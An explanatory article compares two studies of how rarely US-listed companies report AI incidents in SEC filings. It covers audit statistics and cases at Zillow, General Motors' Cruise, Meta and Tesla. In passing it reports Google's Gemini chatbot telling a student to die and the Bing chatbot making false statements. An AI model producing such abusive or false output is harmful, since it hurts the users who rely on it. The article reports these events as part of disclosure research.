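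The matching of incidents to companies is less reliable when a record names several companies. To test the matching, a second coder independently chose the company for 80 incidents, including all 27 with more than one listed candidate. The coders agreed on 66 of the 80 (82.5%, kappa 0.79). All 14 disagreements were among those 27, so the coders chose different companies for about half of the incidents with several candidates. On review, the researchers kept their own choice in ten cases and accepted the second coder's in four.

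None of the 14 involves a T1 or T2 disclosure, so the disagreements don't cast doubt on the seven. But the researchers may have read the wrong company's filings for some of the other incidents. They could have tested this by searching the second company's filings too. Instead, they dropped the disputed incidents, and did the same when they tried different rules for choosing among candidates, so they would still have missed any disclosures by the other companies. At most 27 incidents could be affected. If a second company had disclosed every one of them, the shadow would fall to about 89%, and there is no reason to expect nearly that many disclosures.

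Another objection is that many of these incidents gave the company nothing to report. Counting only severe incidents, or leaving out those in which the company was a bystander, partly answers this, since the shadow stays above 95% either way. But severity here means harm to people, not importance to investors, and accusations in the database don't always hold up. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 563*, for instance, describes a Cruise robotaxi that was at first blamed for delaying an ambulance whose patient later died. Subsequent reports cleared Cruise, and the record's title now reflects this. That record may not be among the 307, but a company would have little reason to describe such an event to its shareholders. Recalculating the shadow can't separate incidents like this from ones that investors would have wanted to know about.

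### Disclosures the search may have missed

Missed disclosures would be the most direct challenge to the count of seven, so the researchers checked for them. They picked 40 incidents at random from the shadow, 20 in T3 and 20 in T4, and read all the relevant filings in full without using the search terms. They found no T1 or T2 disclosure that the original search had missed.

No misses in 40 doesn't mean that the search never misses anything. Suppose it overlooked a disclosure for a fraction *m* of the incidents in the shadow. The probability that an audited incident is not a miss is 1 − *m*, so the probability of 40 clean results in a row is (1 − *m*)^40. If *m* were 2%, this would happen about 45% of the time, and a clean audit would be no surprise. The upper limit is the value of *m* at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

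> (1 − m)^40 = 0.05
>
> m = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

The miss rate is therefore below 7.2%, with 95% confidence. When a drug trial finds no case of some side effect, safety researchers often estimate the same kind of limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of people observed. Here the rule gives 3/40, or 7.5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex.

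Subgroups matter in this audit, because the 40 incidents don't resemble the shadow they came from. Half of them were T4, but T4 makes up only 22 of the 300 incidents in the shadow. The researchers therefore checked nearly all of T4 and just 20 of the 278 incidents in T3, about one in fourteen. The 7.2% describes an even mix of the two codes. Chincholikar and Chawla don't give a separate limit for T3, but the same formula supplies one:

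> m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

The audit alone can't rule out that the search missed a disclosure for as many as 13.9% of the 278 T3 incidents, or about 39. Moving all 39 out of the shadow would leave 261 of the 307 incidents in it, or 85%. That is well below 92.5%, the bottom of the researchers' range, and below the lower end of every interval they give for the shadow.

This limit is pessimistic, since the most likely number of misses, given none in 20, is zero. An exact formula also lets readers choose a confidence level other than 95%, an advantage over the rule of three that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* describes. At 80% confidence, the limit for T3 falls to 7.7%, or about 21 incidents, and the shadow would be about 91%. The original search also went beyond keywords.

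A better audit would have been easy to design. Reading the filings for two more T4 incidents would have removed the uncertainty about that code, and the rest of the time would have been better spent on T3. To bring the T3 limit down to 2%, the researchers would have needed to check about 150 T3 incidents and find no misses. That is a lot of reading, though many of the incidents share a company and a year, and therefore the same filings.

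The audit also tests only whether the search missed a passage. It can't show whether a passage counts as a disclosure, which is what the two coders disagreed about.

Some outside evidence suggests that the search missed few disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to code the filings and drew their 1,901 incidents from three databases, including the AIID. They found that the company itself had reported the incident in 33 cases, or 1.7%, and they describe this as matching the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found for T1. If the search had missed 39 disclosures, the share of incidents with a substantive disclosure would be 46 of 307, or 15%, nearly nine times the share in the larger study.

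The two studies are not fully independent, since some of the same incidents are probably in both. Allmendinger and colleagues examined only passages built around a sentence that names AI or an AI technique or system, so they too could miss an event that a company describes in other words. The disclosures that both searches most likely missed are those like a note to the accounts that describes a lawsuit without mentioning the AI system behind it. Allmendinger and colleagues' figure counts incidents that companies reported, so it is a better check on T1 than on T2.

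## The seven incidents that reached filings

The seven disclosed incidents come from four companies. This is where Chincholikar and Chawla found each one:

| AIID number | Company | Date in the AIID | Subject of the record | Where it appeared | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | Zillow | 2 Nov 2021 | Closure of a home-buying business | 8-K | T1 |
| 726 | General Motors | 2 Oct 2023 | Robotaxi dragging a pedestrian | 10-K, Business and Risk Factors; 8-K | T1 |
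| 596 | General Motors | 17 Oct 2023 | Federal investigation of robotaxis | 10-K, Business and Risk Factors | T1 |
| 733 | General Motors | 9 Jun 2024 | Scoring of drivers without their knowledge | 10-Q, Commitments and Contingencies | T2, later T1 |
| 997 | Meta | 28 Feb 2023 | Pirated books as AI training data | Legal Proceedings | T1 |
| 534 | Meta | 29 Apr 2021 | Lawsuit over algorithms' effects on children | 10-K, Commitments and Contingencies | T2 |
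| 711 | Tesla | 26 Apr 2024 | Federal investigation of an Autopilot recall | Legal Proceedings | T2 |

The article doesn't date these filings or reprint the passages, but readers can work out which three of the seven disclosures appeared within six months. Zillow's came on the date of the incident. General Motors filed only one annual report in the year after the two robotaxi incidents, the one for 2023. A company of its size must file within 60 days of the year's end, so those two disclosures took five months at most. The four slower disclosures are therefore the ones for incidents 733, 997, 534 and 711.

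### Zillow's $304 million write-down

Zillow Offers bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Early in each purchase, it used the Zestimate, Zillow's machine-learning estimate of a home's value. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 149* attributes the failure of the business to this tool, which allegedly could not forecast prices three to six months ahead in a fast-moving market. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

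Zillow Group's *Form 8-K* (2021), filed that day, gives three separate amounts:

- a $304.4 million write-down of inventory, meaning the homes it owned, which Zillow had already recorded
- a further $240 million to $265 million that it expected to lose on homes it had agreed to buy but didn't yet own
- $175 million to $230 million in expected costs of closing the business, such as severance pay and ending its financing arrangements

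Chincholikar and Chawla describe the $304 million as charges to wind down the business in their text, but as an inventory write-down in their table. The filing shows the table is right. This kind of write-down is the difference between what a company paid for something and what it now expects to get for it. If Zillow had paid $400,000 for a house and now expected to sell it for $380,000, with $15,000 in selling costs, it would write down $35,000. The $304.4 million averages roughly $31,000 for each home bought that quarter.

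The write-down was clearly large enough to matter to investors. It accounted for about 90% of the $339 million pre-tax loss that Zillow Group (2021) reported for the quarter in its earnings press release.

The pricing tool's share of the $304 million is harder to work out, and Zillow gave no breakdown. Zillow took the write-down because it had paid too much for homes, so bad price forecasts are close to the direct cause. But people decided how far to trust the forecasts and how fast to buy, and the same forecasting error would have cost far less on 1,000 homes than on 9,680. Zillow also couldn't renovate and resell homes quickly enough, so it was still holding them when the market changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had at first blamed a labour shortage, before it became clear that the company had misread the market. The $304 million is best understood as the cost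 of overpaying for homes, with the algorithm as one of the causes.

ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow gave further reasons for closing Zillow Offers. The company said the business could be consistently profitable only at a very large scale, which would have required too much capital and made earnings too volatile.

In the 8-K, Zillow disclosed how much money it had lost, how much more it expected to lose, and that its board blamed "home pricing unpredictability, capacity constraints and other operational challenges". It did not mention AI, an algorithm or the Zestimate in the text of the form. The case still meets the definition of T1, because the facts leave no doubt about which event Zillow was describing. But only an investor who already knew how Zillow priced homes could have recognised this as an AI failure.

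The study's table lists the disclosure under Items 2.02 and 8.01 of the 8-K, but this filing uses 2.02 (results) and 2.05 (costs of closing a business). Either the researchers also used another filing or the table has the wrong item. The code would be the same either way.

The order of events is a bigger problem for interpreting the case. The AIID dates the incident to 2 November 2021, the day of the filing, and the first news story in its record is about Zillow's earnings report. Journalists learned of the closure and the size of the loss because Zillow announced them to investors. The study examines whether incidents reach filings after becoming publicly known, but Zillow's filing helped make this one public.

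### The Cruise crash and its $478 million adjustment

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then moved towards the side of the street, dragging her about 20 feet. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 726* reports that Cruise later settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million.

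General Motors covered the crash in the business description and risk factors of its annual report. It also reported a $478 million "Cruise restructuring" adjustment among the special items in an 8-K. Special items are costs that a company considers unusual and leaves out of the adjusted profit figure that companies often publish alongside the official one. General Motors attributed the $478 million to suspending and restructuring its self-driving operations, so the figure is neither a fine nor an estimate of the harm to the pedestrian. It is 40 to 60 times the reported settlement.

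The robotaxi's software seems to have been at fault for the dragging. In November, Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise was recalling all 950 of its cars for an update that would keep them stationary after a similar crash. But several decisions came between the software error and the $478 million charge. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's right to operate driverless taxis and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*, accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. That accusation is about what people at Cruise did after the crash. General Motors' managers then decided how much of the business to keep. The same software error could have led to a much smaller charge if the company or the regulator had responded differently, and the study doesn't divide the sum between these causes.

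Incident 596 is the investigation into Cruise that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened two weeks later. Fortune (2023) lists the crash of 2 October among the events that prompted the investigation, so the two incidents overlap. Counting them as one would leave six disclosures among 306 incidents, or 2.0%.

General Motors also disclosed the investigation in its business description and risk factors, and it reported no money set aside specifically for it. Chincholikar and Chawla coded both Cruise incidents as T1 because the passages identify what happened. An investor who skipped the risk factors as boilerplate would have missed part of this account.

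### Why OnStar Smart Driver moved from T2 to T1

General Motors' third case concerns driving data. For years the company collected it through OnStar Smart Driver, a feature that gave drivers feedback. Some drivers said they had been enrolled without knowing it. Shibu reported in *Entrepreneur* that General Motors passed details such as hard braking and acceleration to two data brokers, LexisNexis and Verisk, and that insurance rates rose for some drivers. The company ended the practice in March 2024.

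The researchers found a passage about the matter in the "Commitments and Contingencies" note of a 10-Q. They first coded it as T2, then moved it to T1 when they reviewed the disputed codes.

The article reports this change without giving reasons, but the requirement that a T1 passage identify the event may explain it. Readers can't tell what a company is accused of doing if it writes only that it faces consumer lawsuits over privacy, but they can if it explains that the lawsuits are about collecting driving data through its cars and sharing it with data brokers. Both passages are about a legal matter, and the code depends on how much of the underlying conduct the company describes. An investor who reads the fuller description learns which product caused the trouble, not only that General Motors might have to pay.

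The match to the database is looser than a T1 code suggests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 733* is mainly about insurers that allegedly score drivers with data from cars and phone apps. It names General Motors as one of 11 organisations that used such systems, but doesn't mention OnStar Smart Driver. The 11 also include two listed insurers, Progressive and Allstate. If the researchers had assigned the incident to either insurer, they would have searched different filings and might have found nothing.

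The AIID's incident date, 9 June 2024, is also late. ABA Journal's *Cadillac owner's driving data was shared with insurers without his knowledge* describes a proposed class action that a Florida driver filed against General Motors, OnStar and LexisNexis on 13 March, almost three months earlier. The lawsuit therefore predates the study's twelve-month search period, which would also have excluded any mention of it in General Motors' first-quarter report, due in early May.

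### Meta's two lawsuits

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 997* is about Meta's alleged use of LibGen, a large online library of pirated books, to train its Llama language models. The record also lists OpenAI as an alleged user of LibGen, but OpenAI had no listed shares, so Meta was the only company to search. Most of the details come from *Kadrey et al. v. Meta Platforms*, a copyright lawsuit by a group of authors, which the database's *Report 4999* describes as one of the earliest over AI training.

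Meta named a suit in the Legal Proceedings section of a filing, and Chincholikar and Chawla coded this as T1. Investors can use the case name to look up the court records and follow the dispute, but they learn much less about the incident from the filing alone.

This T1 code is harder to defend than Zillow's. The AIID's editors took the incident date, 28 February 2023, from court exhibits that lawyers filed in 2025, so the study searched only filings up to February 2024. The most damaging allegations became public almost a year later. On 9 January 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reported on newly unredacted documents in which the authors alleged that Meta's chief executive had approved the use of the dataset. A filing from 2023 or early 2024 could mention that authors were suing over AI training, but it could hardly have described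 these later allegations. Another coder might reasonably call the disclosure T2, which would lower the T1 count but leave the total at seven.

Meta's other case, *Incident 534* in the AI Incident Database, is itself a lawsuit. Ohio's attorney general accuses the company, then called Facebook, of violating securities law by misleading the public about how it controlled its algorithms and how its products affected children. The database dates the incident to 29 April 2021, but the news reports in the record call the company Meta, a name it adopted at the end of that October. The lawsuit therefore came about six months or more after the incident date, which helps explain why the disclosure took longer than six months to appear.

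The researchers found the passage in the notes to the accounts in Meta's 10-K for 2021, the only annual report in the search period. They coded it as T2 because it reported the legal matter without describing the underlying events in enough detail. Investors can learn from such a passage that a claim exists and could cost the company money, but not what the algorithms allegedly did to children, which is why the case was in the database.

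### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles with its Autopilot driver-assistance system. *Incident 711* in the AI Incident Database begins four months later, when NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem. By then, the regulator had linked Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal.

Tesla's disclosure was in Legal Proceedings, in passages about matters involving NHTSA and the Department of Justice. Investors could learn from these passages that federal agencies were investigating the company, but the researchers classified the disclosure as T2 because they judged that it didn't identify the underlying incident specifically enough.

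This case shows that the two codes can be hard to tell apart. The records for Tesla's incident 711 and General Motors' incident 596 are both about NHTSA investigations of automated driving, yet Tesla's disclosure is coded T2 and General Motors' is coded T1. General Motors may well have described the events behind its investigation more fully. But if the recorded incident is itself an investigation, a passage that clearly identifies the investigation also identifies the incident, so there is a good argument for T1. The same argument applies to Ohio's lawsuit against Meta. This ambiguity may partly explain why the second coder didn't assign T2 to any of the three original cases.

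### The route through accounts, courts and regulators

Each of the seven incidents in the filings involved a financial charge, a lawsuit or an official investigation. Two involved large sums, $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at General Motors. The other five, which all involved lawsuits or regulators, had no quantified loss in the filings.

The Zillow case is the only one of the seven in which the database lists the company itself among those harmed. The harm from its AI system was largely the same as the harm to its shareholders. In the other six cases, the people harmed were pedestrians, drivers, authors or children, and the filings mostly covered what courts, regulators or the company's own managers did afterwards.

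Two carmakers, General Motors and Tesla, account for four of the seven. They disclosed 4 of their 50 incidents (8%), compared with 3 of 257 (1.2%) at all other companies. Part of the reason may be that cars have a federal safety regulator, so a crash can quickly lead to an investigation or recall, which company lawyers are used to reporting. This wouldn't explain the OnStar case, though, which is about privacy.

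By contrast, companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and none of the 57 errors by generative AI. Chance could easily explain either absence alone, but it is less likely to explain both. If no incident belongs to both groups, seven disclosures spread at random over the 307 incidents would miss all 127 only about 2% of the time. Counting the Cruise incidents as one raises this to about 4%. Even that figure probably overstates the evidence against chance, because the two groups were singled out for having no disclosures.

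It is plausible that these groups differ from the rest. A chatbot's false answer or a faked video on a social network seldom forces a company to write down an asset, and no US agency investigates false content the way NHTSA investigates cars.

### Why the pattern can't show what caused disclosure

Before looking at the results, Chincholikar and Chawla expected disclosures to be mainly about incidents with financial effects or formal legal consequences. The seven cases fit this expectation, but the researchers don't claim that money or litigation caused any of the disclosures.

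The fit with the researchers' expectation is partly circular, because every T2 case has a legal consequence by definition. The T2 cases could not have contradicted that expectation, whatever the real reasons for disclosure were.

Leaving out T2 removes only some of the circularity. A T1 passage could simply describe an error and its fix, without any legal consequence, so it is informative that none of the T1 cases does. But incident 596 is a federal investigation, so its database record already includes a legal consequence. The passages for incidents 997 and 733 come from parts of the filings that deal with lawsuits and possible losses. Only Zillow and the Cruise crash are free of this problem, and in Zillow's case the filing helped to create the incident record.

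There is also a missing comparison. To know whether lawsuits and losses make disclosure more likely, one would need to know how many of the 300 undisclosed incidents had them too, and the study doesn't report this. The number makes a great difference:

| If this many of the 307 incidents had led to a lawsuit, investigation or large loss | Disclosed among those | Disclosed among the rest |
|---|---|---|
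| 30 | 7 of 30 (23%) | 0 of 277 |
| 200 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 0 of 107 |

If 30 of the 307 incidents had legal or financial consequences, the association between those consequences and disclosure would be very strong. If 200 did, all seven disclosed incidents would fall in that group by chance about 5% of the time, and almost all incidents with such consequences would still have gone undisclosed. The true number is probably between 30 and 200.

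At least one lawsuit seems not to have led to a disclosure. The AI Incident Database links Meta's LibGen record to a similar incident from December 2023, in which the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles to train AI. Under the study's matching rules, that incident should belong to Microsoft, and the researchers found no T1 or T2 disclosure for any of Microsoft's 35 incidents. If it is in the sample, the study counted an AI copyright suit as disclosed at Meta but not a rather similar one at Microsoft. The companies may have judged the importance of the suits differently, or the coders may have used different thresholds for disclosure.

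Even a strong association would not show what caused a company to disclose an incident, because the possible causes tend to occur together. The Cruise crash brought a serious injury, national news coverage, a suspended permit, a recall, a federal investigation and a costly restructuring within a few months. Any of these might have led General Motors to write about the crash, and we can't tell which from a single case. Disclosure can also cause litigation rather than result from it, as when a company announces a loss, its share price falls and shareholders sue.

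A better test would start with the incidents instead of the filings. Researchers could use court documents and news reports to identify which of the 307 incidents led to a lawsuit, an investigation or a recorded loss, without knowing how each incident had been coded. They could then compare disclosure rates between those incidents and the rest. Seven disclosures would still be too few to separate the effect of money from that of litigation, and Chincholikar and Chawla accept that this would take a larger sample with more disclosed cases.

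## Whether companies had warned of the risk beforehand

Chincholikar and Chawla did not check whether the general warnings they found in company filings had appeared before the incident. For each of 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues compared the type of risk involved with the types the company had warned about both before the incident and in its next regular report.

For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. For nearly all the rest, the company had disclosed the type of risk beforehand, and companies seldom revised the warning to reflect what had happened.

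### Three databases and 18,229 filings

The incidents come from the AIID and two other collections. One is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent public repository that began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It is somewhat broader than the AIID. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites reports of demonstrable harm and of cases where a system's secrecy contributed to a controversy.

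The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs the other collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Much of the work is automatic. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly have occurred) and unrelated news. The OECD does not verify the articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

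Allmendinger and colleagues screened the OECD's records for actual harm and merged records of the same event. They did not screen AIAAIC's entries for harm, so a few may be controversies without a clear harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone.

The researchers also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. These include the forms that foreign companies file with the SEC, which the 307-incident study excluded.

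Only 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents could be matched to company filings. In 6,771 of the others, no company that files with the SEC had built or used the system. (OpenAI, which was private, had more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet.) Another 329 lacked a usable filing either before or after the incident. The matched incidents are not representative of the full set. Deliberate misuse, such as scams and propaganda, makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, because records of misuse often name no company. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents.

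### Matching an incident with a warning

A company can't describe a specific incident in its risk factors before it happens, so the researchers had to match warnings to incidents by type of risk. They used the 24 types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which include false or misleading information, loss of privacy, and fraud.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, read the records and news articles on each incident and assigned it one risk type from a list. It then used the same list to label passages from the Risk Factors sections of filings. Each passage was a sentence that named AI or an AI system, plus the sentences immediately before and after it. A label counted only if the model supported it with a word-for-word quotation.

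To check the model's labels, a person separately labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages and agreed closely with the model (kappa 0.92 and 0.89). Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model from the same developer, recoded a tenth of the incidents and also agreed well on risk type. This agreement is weaker evidence than the human check, since related models may make the same mistakes.

For each incident, the researchers identified the warnings in force at the time, which were those in the company's last annual report and any quarterly reports filed between that report and the incident. They then looked at the company's next annual or quarterly report. If several companies were involved, a warning from any of them was enough, whereas Chincholikar and Chawla searched only one company per incident.

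Whether a warning counts as earlier depends on the date used for the incident. The researchers used the day the harm began where they could find it, and otherwise the date in the database. Where they knew both, the database date was a median of 117 days later. A company could add a warning between the two dates and seem to have foreseen the problem. When the researchers used the database date for every incident, 106 incidents moved into the group with an earlier warning, but 47% still had none at either point.

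The matching is strict in some ways and generous in others. In March 2020, Stanford researchers reported that speech recognition tools from five companies, including Microsoft, made nearly twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. Microsoft had already warned in its August 2019 annual report that AI datasets might "contain biased information". The coders classed this warning as discrimination and the incident as unequal performance across groups, a separate type, so the incident counts as having had no warning, though many readers would think the warning fits. But a single word in a list of AI risks is enough for a match. A company that mentions "cybersecurity" in such a list counts as having disclosed the risk of attacks on its AI systems.

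### The four outcomes

| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type disclosed at the next filing | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

The labels describe only the text of the filings. An incident is labeled "missed" if the coders found its risk type in neither filing, and the researchers state that this does not show a breach of any duty. The seven "dropped" cases are also harmless, since four followed settled lawsuits and three concerned temporary arrangements for reviewing content during remote work.

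Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 illustrate the two main outcomes. In the first, a graduate student in Michigan was asking Google's Gemini chatbot about the challenges facing ageing adults when it called him a burden on society and told him to die. Google said in a statement that the response broke its policies and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones (CBS News, *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*).

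Alphabet had warned in its January 2024 annual report that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", along with inaccuracies, discrimination and other problems. The coders classed the incident as exposure to toxic content, which matches that warning, so the incident counts as covered. Alphabet repeated the warning in its February 2025 annual report, adding only "violation of rights of publicity" to the list. An investor who compared the two passages could not have learned from them that anything had happened.

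In the other incident, independent news sites in Turkey lost readers after Google changed its search and news algorithms. Allmendinger and colleagues put the loss of traffic at 60–80%, a figure from the journalist Bahadır Özgür, who is quoted in Duvar English's *Google restrictions threaten independent media in Turkey, spark backlash*. Editors at the affected sites made similar claims. In March 2025, after a further round of changes, a Google spokesperson said that the company's updates did not target individual websites (Hayatsever and Erkoyun, 2025, *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes*). One of the sites, Gazete Duvar, had just announced that it was closing, and blamed both lost revenue and inflation.

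The coders found no matching risk type in Alphabet's reports from before or after this incident, so it counts as missed. Alphabet had written that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but that phrase is too general to match any of the 24 types.

### What companies changed afterwards

Most companies left their warnings alone. This is what happened to the relevant passages after the 845 covered incidents:

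| Next filing | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | 378 | 45% |
| Changed, but with nothing new on this type of risk | 368 | 44% |
| More detail on this type of risk | 66 | 8% |
| New text naming the technology, product or harm involved | 23 | 3% |
| Company reported the incident itself | 10 | 1% |

Tesla made one of the 23 specific revisions when it named its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing after a fatal crash. Those 23 are about 1% of all 1,901 incidents.

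Companies that had not warned of a risk rarely began to do so after an incident. After 99 (9%) of the 1,049 incidents without an earlier warning, the company added that type of risk to its filings, and in 23 of those cases it reported the incident itself. Including the ten from the table, companies reported 33 incidents, or 1.7% of the total.

### Which harms companies warn about

The researchers grouped some of the risk types into broader categories. System failures are cases in which an AI system gives false information, works unreliably or falls to an attack. Social system harms are damage to the shared supply of information, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. Combining their counts gives this comparison:

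| Kind of harm | Incidents | Missed, all years | Missed, before 2024 | Missed, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 33% | 46% | 19% |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, unsafe use, employment | 688 | 59% | 76% | 30% |
| Social system harms | 169 | 98% | 99% | 96% |

Companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures and 2% of social system harms. Warnings about the first two groups have become much more common, while those about the third have barely changed.

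The overall share of incidents missed has fallen from 68% to 26% since 2022, but the number missed stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per quarter. The number with a matching warning rose from about 20 per quarter in 2021 to about 70. The databases were recording more incidents, and companies had broadened their warnings enough to match most of the additional ones.

Companies differed widely. Tesla had already disclosed the type of risk involved in 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% at Alphabet, 41% at Meta, 17% at Apple (12 of 72) and 5% at Amazon (8 of 150). In December 2018, for example, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The coders found no mention of any harm from AI in Amazon's annual reports of that period. One plausible reason is that an accident like this is tiny relative to Amazon's revenue.

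### How much the contrast depends on the method

A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. To account for this, the researchers rechecked the filings 1,000 times, each time after shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year.

Suppose a company had three chatbot errors and one disinformation case in a year, and had warned only about errors. The warning matches the three errors but not the disinformation case. If the four risk labels are shuffled at random among the incidents, each incident has a three-in-four chance of receiving the "error" label. The total is still three matches out of four, but the disinformation case is now as likely to match as the others.

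Companies had warned beforehand of the risk in 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms, compared with 54% and 29% in the shuffled data. The overall share of incidents with earlier warnings was 45% in both. Luck can't explain why companies so rarely warn about social system harms. Differences between companies don't explain it either, since Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft each had a gap of more than 55 percentage points between the two kinds of harm in their own filings.

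The choice of 24 types matters more. The MIT repository also sorts them into seven broad domains, and the researchers repeated the match with these, and then again by counting a warning about any AI harm at all:

| What counts as a match | Missed, all incidents | Missed, system failures | Missed, social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same risk domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
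| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Social system harms are the risks most often missing from companies' warnings at every level, but the figure drops from 98% to 58% when risks are grouped into the seven domains. This grouping puts damage to the information supply together with simple false information, so a warning about inaccurate chatbots counts for both. The researchers consider this too loose, which is reasonable because a chatbot getting a date wrong is a different problem from a collapse in traffic to a country's independent press. However, the 98% figure depends on treating the two as separate risks.

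The bottom row shows that 485 incidents, about half of those missed, happened at companies whose filings did not warn of any harm from AI, either before or after the incident.

As a further check, two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each compared 94 covered incidents with the matched warnings to see whether the warnings described the harm. Each accepted 89. Opus classified 46 of the warnings it accepted as being about the same kind of system and 43 as general. A valid match on risk type can therefore involve a warning that gives investors very little information, such as Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed", which covered its Bing chatbot's false statements.

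The two models did not reread a sample of missed incidents to look for warnings that the method had overlooked, so the study may have left some out. For example, a social media company might describe the spread of false news on its platform without using any term for AI, and the study would not count the passage. Overlooked warnings could be more common for social system harms than for system failures, because it is easier to discuss propaganda than a faulty chatbot without mentioning AI.

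### How half and 98% can both be right

Chincholikar and Chawla found no report of the event or its legal consequences for 97.7% of their incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found no warning for 50% of theirs. The two figures measure different things, and the larger study contains enough information to put both side by side:

| | Company reported the incident | Company didn't report it | Total |
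|---|---|---|---|
| Had warned of the risk type | 10 | 842 | 852 |
| Had not warned of it | 23 | 1,026 | 1,049 |
| **Total** | **33** | **1,868** | **1,901** |

The 97.7% corresponds to the middle column, which here holds 98.3% of the incidents. Whether a company had warned of a risk also seems to have little to do with whether it reported an incident. Companies reported 1.2% of the incidents whose risk type they had disclosed and 2.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

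The larger study covers the Gemini incident. If the incident is also among the 307, it is in the disclosure shadow, because Chincholikar and Chawla found no T1 or T2 disclosure for any of Alphabet's 86 incidents. Alphabet had warned of harmful content but did not identify this case, so both studies' codes would be correct.

The reporting rates are similar partly because the studies defined reporting similarly. Allmendinger and colleagues also counted a lawsuit or recall as a report if a reader could connect it with the incident. But they generally checked only the next regular report and current reports up to 90 days after the database date. Four of the seven disclosures in the smaller study took more than six months, so the larger study probably missed some late disclosures.

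There is a less obvious puzzle in the warnings. Only 7% of the 307 incidents had no related language in the filings (T4), yet half of the 1,901 were missed. The difference comes mainly from what each study accepted as a warning:

| Standard | Share of incidents that met it |
|---|---|
| Same technology and same harm, or better (T1, T2, T3a) | 30% of 307 |
| Same risk type | 50% of 1,901 |
| Any harm from AI | 74% of 1,901 |
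| Same technology or same harm, or better (T1 to T3) | 93% of 307 |

The rows use different samples, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that the share of incidents with a warning can fall almost anywhere between 30% and 93%, depending on how closely the warning has to match the incident.

### Why warnings spread and event reports don't

Adding a warning takes little effort, and one warning can cover many later incidents. The passage in Alphabet's January 2024 report mentions eight of the 24 risk types, and the company could reprint it every year whatever happened. But to report an event, a company has to write about a specific failure, and the seven disclosures in the smaller study all involved a charge, a lawsuit or an investigation.

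Companies seem to add warnings in response to the general mood about AI more than their own experience. At the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 13% of the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues tracked disclosed any harm from AI. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. Companies began to disclose a risk type on 972 occasions, 94% of them in 2023 or later. Only 6% of these came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) shows a similar jump among the largest US companies.

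This fits the smaller study, in which event disclosure did not detectably rise over the years. Widespread worry about a new technology gives companies' lawyers a reason to add a paragraph about its risks, but not to describe any particular failure.

### Why developers warned more but reported nothing

The two studies' findings on developers seem to conflict. In the larger study, companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had only built the system (the researchers call these companies "providers"), compared with 38% where they had both built and used it and 24% where they had only used it. In the smaller study, none of the 58 developer-only incidents had a T1 or T2 disclosure.

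Most of the disagreement disappears when warnings about a risk are separated from reports of an event. A company that sells AI has good reason to warn investors that its product could fail, while one that only uses AI may rely on a general warning about defective products, which Allmendinger and colleagues would not count. Companies tend to report events that cost them money, and the company running the system often bears those costs. For example, General Motors suspended and restructured its own robotaxi service, and Zillow closed its home-buying business.

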